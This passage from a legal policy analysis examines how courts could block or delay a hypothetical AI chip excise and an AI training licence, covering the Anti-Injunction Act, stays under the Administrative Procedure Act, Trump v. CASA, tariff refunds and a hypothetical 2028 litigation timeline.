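A cap on the number of licenses would be riskier. The United States promised in the 1990s to keep its market for computer services open, but a panel would have to decide whether that promise covers AI training. In 2005 the Appellate Body ruled that a ban on online gambling broke a similar American promise, because a ban is in effect a quota of zero. The services agreement has its own exceptions for public safety and national security, and a refusal based on a model's tested dangers would fit them much better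 than a limit of ten licenses a year. Antigua, which brought the gambling case, won the right to withhold $21 million a year in protection for American copyrights and other intellectual property, but the United States kept its ban.

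## When a court can block each instrument, and who is repaid

A lawsuit over a major federal law can take years, so a company needs to know whether it must obey the law while it waits. A chipmaker that considers the specimen excise unconstitutional must normally pay the tax, claim a refund and only then sue. A developer that objects to the specimen license can ask a judge to block it before it takes effect.

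### Paying before suing

The Anti-Injunction Act of 1867 bars any suit "for the purpose of restraining the assessment or collection of any tax", even if the tax turns out to be unconstitutional. In 1922, the Supreme Court struck down the child labor tax in a case brought by Drexel Furniture, but on the same day it rejected a suit by the owners of a North Carolina cotton mill to stop officials from collecting that tax. Drexel won because it had already paid the tax and was seeking a refund.

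Courts make an exception when the government has no chance of winning and the challenger would suffer harm that money cannot repair. A chipmaker could rarely show either, since the precedents favor the excise and the IRS pays interest on refunds.

AI developers would pay more for chips without owing the tax themselves. In *South Carolina v. Regan* (1984), the Supreme Court let a state sue early over a tax on its bondholders because the state had no refund to claim and no other way to challenge the tax in court. A developer could cite that case, but a judge would probably answer that the chipmaker can raise the same objections in a refund suit. The chipmaker's suit would be a poor substitute for a developer's free speech claim, because the speech at issue is the developer's.

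*NFIB* reached the Supreme Court early because Congress called the health insurance payment a penalty. The payment was therefore not a "tax" under the Anti-Injunction Act, though it was one under the Constitution. The Court ruled in June 2012, eighteen months before anyone could owe the money. If Congress had written "tax", the challengers would probably have had to wait until 2015, when the first payments came due. A sponsor who called the chip excise an "AI safety fee" to make it more popular might expose it to an immediate lawsuit.

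### The tax and the reports that go with it

The act's protection doesn't extend to everything in the tax code. In 2016 the IRS ordered users of certain small insurance arrangements, and their advisers, to report details that might reveal tax evasion. CIC Services, an adviser, expected this to take hundreds of hours and cost more than $60,000 a year. It sued, arguing that the IRS had skipped public comment. The government replied that the suit was an attempt to block a tax, because advisers who disobeyed would owe a tax penalty.

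The Supreme Court unanimously let the suit go ahead in *CIC Services v. IRS* (2021). The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court's Decision in CIC Services, LLC v. Internal Revenue Service* (2021) sets out Justice Kagan's three reasons. First, reporting was costly in itself. Second, an adviser would owe the penalty only if it withheld information and the IRS then found a violation and chose to impose the penalty. Third, a willful violation was a crime, so without an early suit the company would have had to break the law to get into court. In 2022 a trial judge in Tennessee set the reporting order aside, and the IRS did not finish a replacement until January 2025.

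Kagan also wrote that the Anti-Injunction Act covers taxes meant mainly to change behavior as well as those meant to raise money. A chipmaker therefore could not sue to block the 25% rate before paying the tax, even if a sponsor had given speeches about slowing AI. The Act would probably also bar such a suit against a regulation defining which chips count as accelerators, because that definition determines who owes the tax.

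The reporting rules are easier to block than the tax. A data center owner who had to report each chip's location every three months, owed no tax and faced prison for refusing would have a case very like CIC's. A chipmaker that had to list serial numbers on its tax return would have a weaker case. The Congressional Research Service doubts that the Court would have ruled the same way in *CIC Services* for a taxpayer, who has lower reporting costs and is more directly connected to the tax. Congress could protect the registry by making it part of the return and leaving out criminal penalties. Otherwise, a judge might block the registry while the IRS kept collecting the tax, with fewer records to show who had evaded it.

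Congress could not shield the specimen license from early suits by enforcing it with a tax penalty. Justice Kavanaugh wrote in a concurrence, quoted by Courthouse News, that the Anti-Injunction Act ordinarily does not bar early suits against regulations backed by such penalties. A charge of $2 for every 10^18 operations above the threshold is a tax and not a command, so a developer would have to pay it before suing.

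### Imported chips and the trade court

Suits against the government that arise from tariff laws must instead go to the Court of International Trade, a specialized federal court in New York. Learning Resources, the company named in the title of the 2026 tariff decision, sued in an ordinary federal court in Washington. It won there, but the U.S. Supreme Court ordered its suit dismissed because the tariffs had changed the official tariff schedule, which put the dispute under the trade court's exclusive jurisdiction. Five other small businesses and twelve states had sued in the trade court, and their case ended the tariffs.

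Importers could sue before paying the tariffs, but they still had to pay while the case was on appeal. The trade court ruled against the tariffs in May 2025, about six weeks after the five businesses filed. An appeals court put that ruling on hold, and the government collected the tariffs for almost nine more months.

Disputes over a chip excise could go to the trade court or through ordinary tax refund suits, because the excise covers both imports and American-made chips. The harbor charge in *United States Shoe* was in the tax code, but Congress had told courts to treat it as a customs duty when deciding where a suit belonged, so exporters sued in the trade court. Importers report the Superfund petroleum tax to the IRS on an ordinary excise return, which suggests a tax refund suit. If the chip act named the right court, companies could avoid filing in the wrong one, as Learning Resources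 did. Sending every dispute through the IRS would be simpler, since one court could then hear a case involving both American-made and imported chips.

### The tariff refunds

On March 4, 2026, Judge Richard Eaton of the trade court declared that all importers who had paid the emergency tariffs were entitled to the benefit of the Supreme Court's ruling (Whitlatch and Kirchner (2026), *IEEPA Tariff Updates Since the February Supreme Court Ruling*). More than 330,000 importers had paid about $165 billion (Allen, Egan and colleagues (2026), *Tariff Refund Mechanism Takes Shape After Supreme Court's IEEPA Ruling*). Eaton suspended his order while customs officials built a refund system, and the first refunds went out around May 11.

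By July 31 the government had repaid about $100 billion, including interest, and had accepted about $129 billion in refunds for processing, according to Xinhua's *Trump administration hands back 100 billion USD in tariff refunds* (2026). Baranovsky (2026), in *Charted*, adds up Treasury figures showing $134 billion in customs refunds from May through September, more than the $119 billion in duties collected in those months. The Treasury does not report refunds of the emergency tariffs separately. But customs refunds of every kind came to only $7.5 billion in the previous fiscal year, so nearly all of the $134 billion was probably for the emergency tariffs.

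The rest is slower because customs makes the duty on a shipment final, normally about ten months after it arrives. The refund system at first handled only payments that were not yet final, and customs argued that it needed a court order to repay the others, according to Warner Norcross + Judd's *IEEPA Tariff Refunds*. On July 21, Eaton told customs to reopen those payments, while an appeals court was still considering whether he could give such orders for importers who had never sued (Steptoe's *Trade Court Signals Next Phase of the IEEPA Tariff Refund Process*). Law360's *Next Phase Of IEEPA Refund System 'Temporarily Delayed'* reports that customs delayed the next part of the system in August to make sure it would not disturb other duties. Thousands of importers have sued on their own, which is safer because the trade court's deadline for these claims is two years.

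Tariff refunds go to the importers, including those that raised prices to cover the tariff. Some of the money is reaching consumers, according to CBS News' *How consumers can get a refund for Trump tariffs*, but shoppers who paid the higher prices cannot claim a refund from the Treasury.

Under the fairer rule for federal excises on manufacturers, a manufacturer can get a refund only if it did not pass the tax on, has repaid the buyer, or has the buyer's written consent. If Congress applied that rule to chips and a court later struck the excise down, a laboratory that had bought 30,000 chips could expect to recover $225 million. Without the rule, Nvidia could keep the refund on a tax that its customers had paid.

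Taxpayers who miss the deadline for claiming a refund can lose it even if the tax was unconstitutional. Coal companies once paid a federal tax on coal exports that plainly violated the Export Clause. In *United States v. Clintwood Elkhorn Mining* (2008), the Supreme Court unanimously refused to refund the taxes for 1994 to 1996 because the companies had not filed claims with the IRS in time. Claims are usually due within three years of filing the tax return.

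### Blocking a license before it starts

The Anti-Injunction Act has no equivalent for licensing rules. Since *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner* (1967), in which drugmakers objected to a labeling rule, companies have been able to challenge agency rules before they are enforced. The Administrative Procedure Act lets a court postpone a rule while a case is pending and "set aside" a rule it finds unlawful.

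To get a postponement, usually called a stay, a developer has to show that it will probably win its case and that it would suffer irreparable harm without one. The judge also weighs the harm to others and the public interest. Lost months of training might count as irreparable harm, because developers generally cannot recover lost profits from the government. If the judge accepts that training is speech, the developer can easily show irreparable harm, since courts treat even a short loss of First Amendment rights as irreparable.

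Stays have ended major rules. The Supreme Court suspended the Clean Power Plan in February 2016, before any court had decided whether it was lawful, and the plan never took effect. The Court stopped the workplace vaccination rule ten weeks after publication. But TikTok could not get any court to block the law that threatened to ban it, and the government could defend the specimen license on similar national security grounds. A developer would have some chance of a stay, unlike a chipmaker, but it is far from certain because the license would probably survive on the merits.

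A stay can also backfire, because it postpones an agency's rule but not an act of Congress. If the act banned unlicensed runs from a fixed date and a judge suspended only the application rules, the developer would still need a license but have no way to apply for one. The developer would also have to ask for an injunction against enforcing the act.

### What *Trump v. CASA* changed

An injunction now protects fewer people than it used to. In 2025 three trial judges barred the government from applying President Trump's order on birthright citizenship to anyone in the country. In *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that such universal injunctions probably exceed judges' powers. Justice Barrett reasoned that the Judiciary Act of 1789 gave federal courts only the kinds of remedy that English courts could grant at the time, which generally covered only the parties to a case.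 A judge may still give the plaintiffs complete relief, even if that also benefits others.

*CASA* matters less for a licensing law than it did for citizenship. If six companies train models above 10^26 operations and one wins an injunction, the other five can file nearly identical papers within days. They would have a strong reason to, because their rival could train without waiting for approval. The ruling does more to protect a chip registry, which might cover thousands of owners, including hospitals and universities that would never sue. Those owners could still be covered by a class action, which *CASA* left open.

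Barrett's opinion in *CASA* expressly did not decide whether a court that finds a rule unlawful can cancel it for everyone. The dispute is over whether "set aside" in the Administrative Procedure Act means erasing the rule or only ignoring it in the case at hand. Courts have erased rules for decades. Crowell & Moring's *Another Court Rules CASA Does Not Limit Universal Relief* reports that some courts have held since *CASA* that they still can, and that even a temporary order need not be limited to the plaintiffs. Kavanaugh's concurrence in *CASA* treated setting rules aside as an available remedy. Gorsuch seems to disagree. At an earlier oral argument, he thought it odd that Congress would have put such a sweeping remedy in that part of the act, as the Congressional Research Service's *"Set Aside" and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* recounts.

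On October 14, 2026, the Trump administration asked the Supreme Court to settle the question in a case brought by the Texas Medical Association. Supreme Court Report's *Department of Health and Human Services, et al. v. Texas Medical Association* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate a 76% chance that the justices will take the case. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to Raw Story's *Trump's new Supreme Court bid could keep unlawful rules in force* (2026). If the government won, an unlawful licensing rule would still bind any developer that had not sued.

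### Two cases that start on the same day

Suppose the excise takes effect on January 3, 2028, and the licensing agency publishes its final rule that morning. Under the act, the ban on unlicensed runs begins when the rule takes effect. Most rules can't take effect until at least 30 days after publication, and major rules until at least 60. This rule is major, so the ban begins on March 3.

The chipmaker sells a $30,000 accelerator and owes $7,500. Taxpayers generally have to pay a whole tax bill before they can sue, but the Supreme Court suggested in *Flora v. United States* (1960) that an excise is divisible, so a company can pay the tax on one sale and sue for a refund as a test case. The IRS can still collect the tax on the other chips, with penalties for late payment. After filing its refund claim, the company has to wait six months to sue unless the IRS answers sooner. If the IRS rejects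 the claim, the company has two years to sue.

The laboratory sues on January 3 and asks for a stay of the rule. In this example, a judge grants the stay just before March 3, and the laboratory immediately starts the 96-day run of 10^26 operations described earlier, made slightly larger to exceed the threshold.

| Date in 2028 | Chipmaker | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| January 3 | Sells the chip and owes $7,500 | Sues and asks for a stay |
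| End of January | Deposits the tax | Waits for a ruling |
| March 3 | Owes tax on every new sale | Starts its run, because of the stay |
| May 1 | Files its quarterly return and a refund claim | Is about 60% of the way through the run |
| June 7 | Waits for the IRS | Finishes the run |
| November 1 | Can sue if the IRS has not answered | Has had a trained model for almost five months |

Without the stay, the laboratory would need a license from March 3 while it appealed. The excise would apply with or without the stay. If the chipmaker's suit lasted until the end of 2030, the IRS would have collected $22.5 billion on three million chips by then.

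A refund would return the money but not the lost computing power. A laboratory with $900 million to spend could buy 30,000 untaxed chips but only 24,000 taxed ones. If the Supreme Court struck the tax down three years later, the laboratory would already have spent those years training on a smaller cluster.

Congress could make the licensing requirement harder for courts to suspend. During the Second World War, it sent challenges to price controls to a special court and barred judges from suspending the controls while a case was pending. The Supreme Court upheld that arrangement in *Yakus v. United States* (1944). A similar clause might keep an AI licensing requirement in force during a lawsuit, but *Yakus* concerned beef sales rather than speech. If a court decided that training a model was speech, a ban on early relief would conflict with the prompt judicial review that *Freedman* requires.
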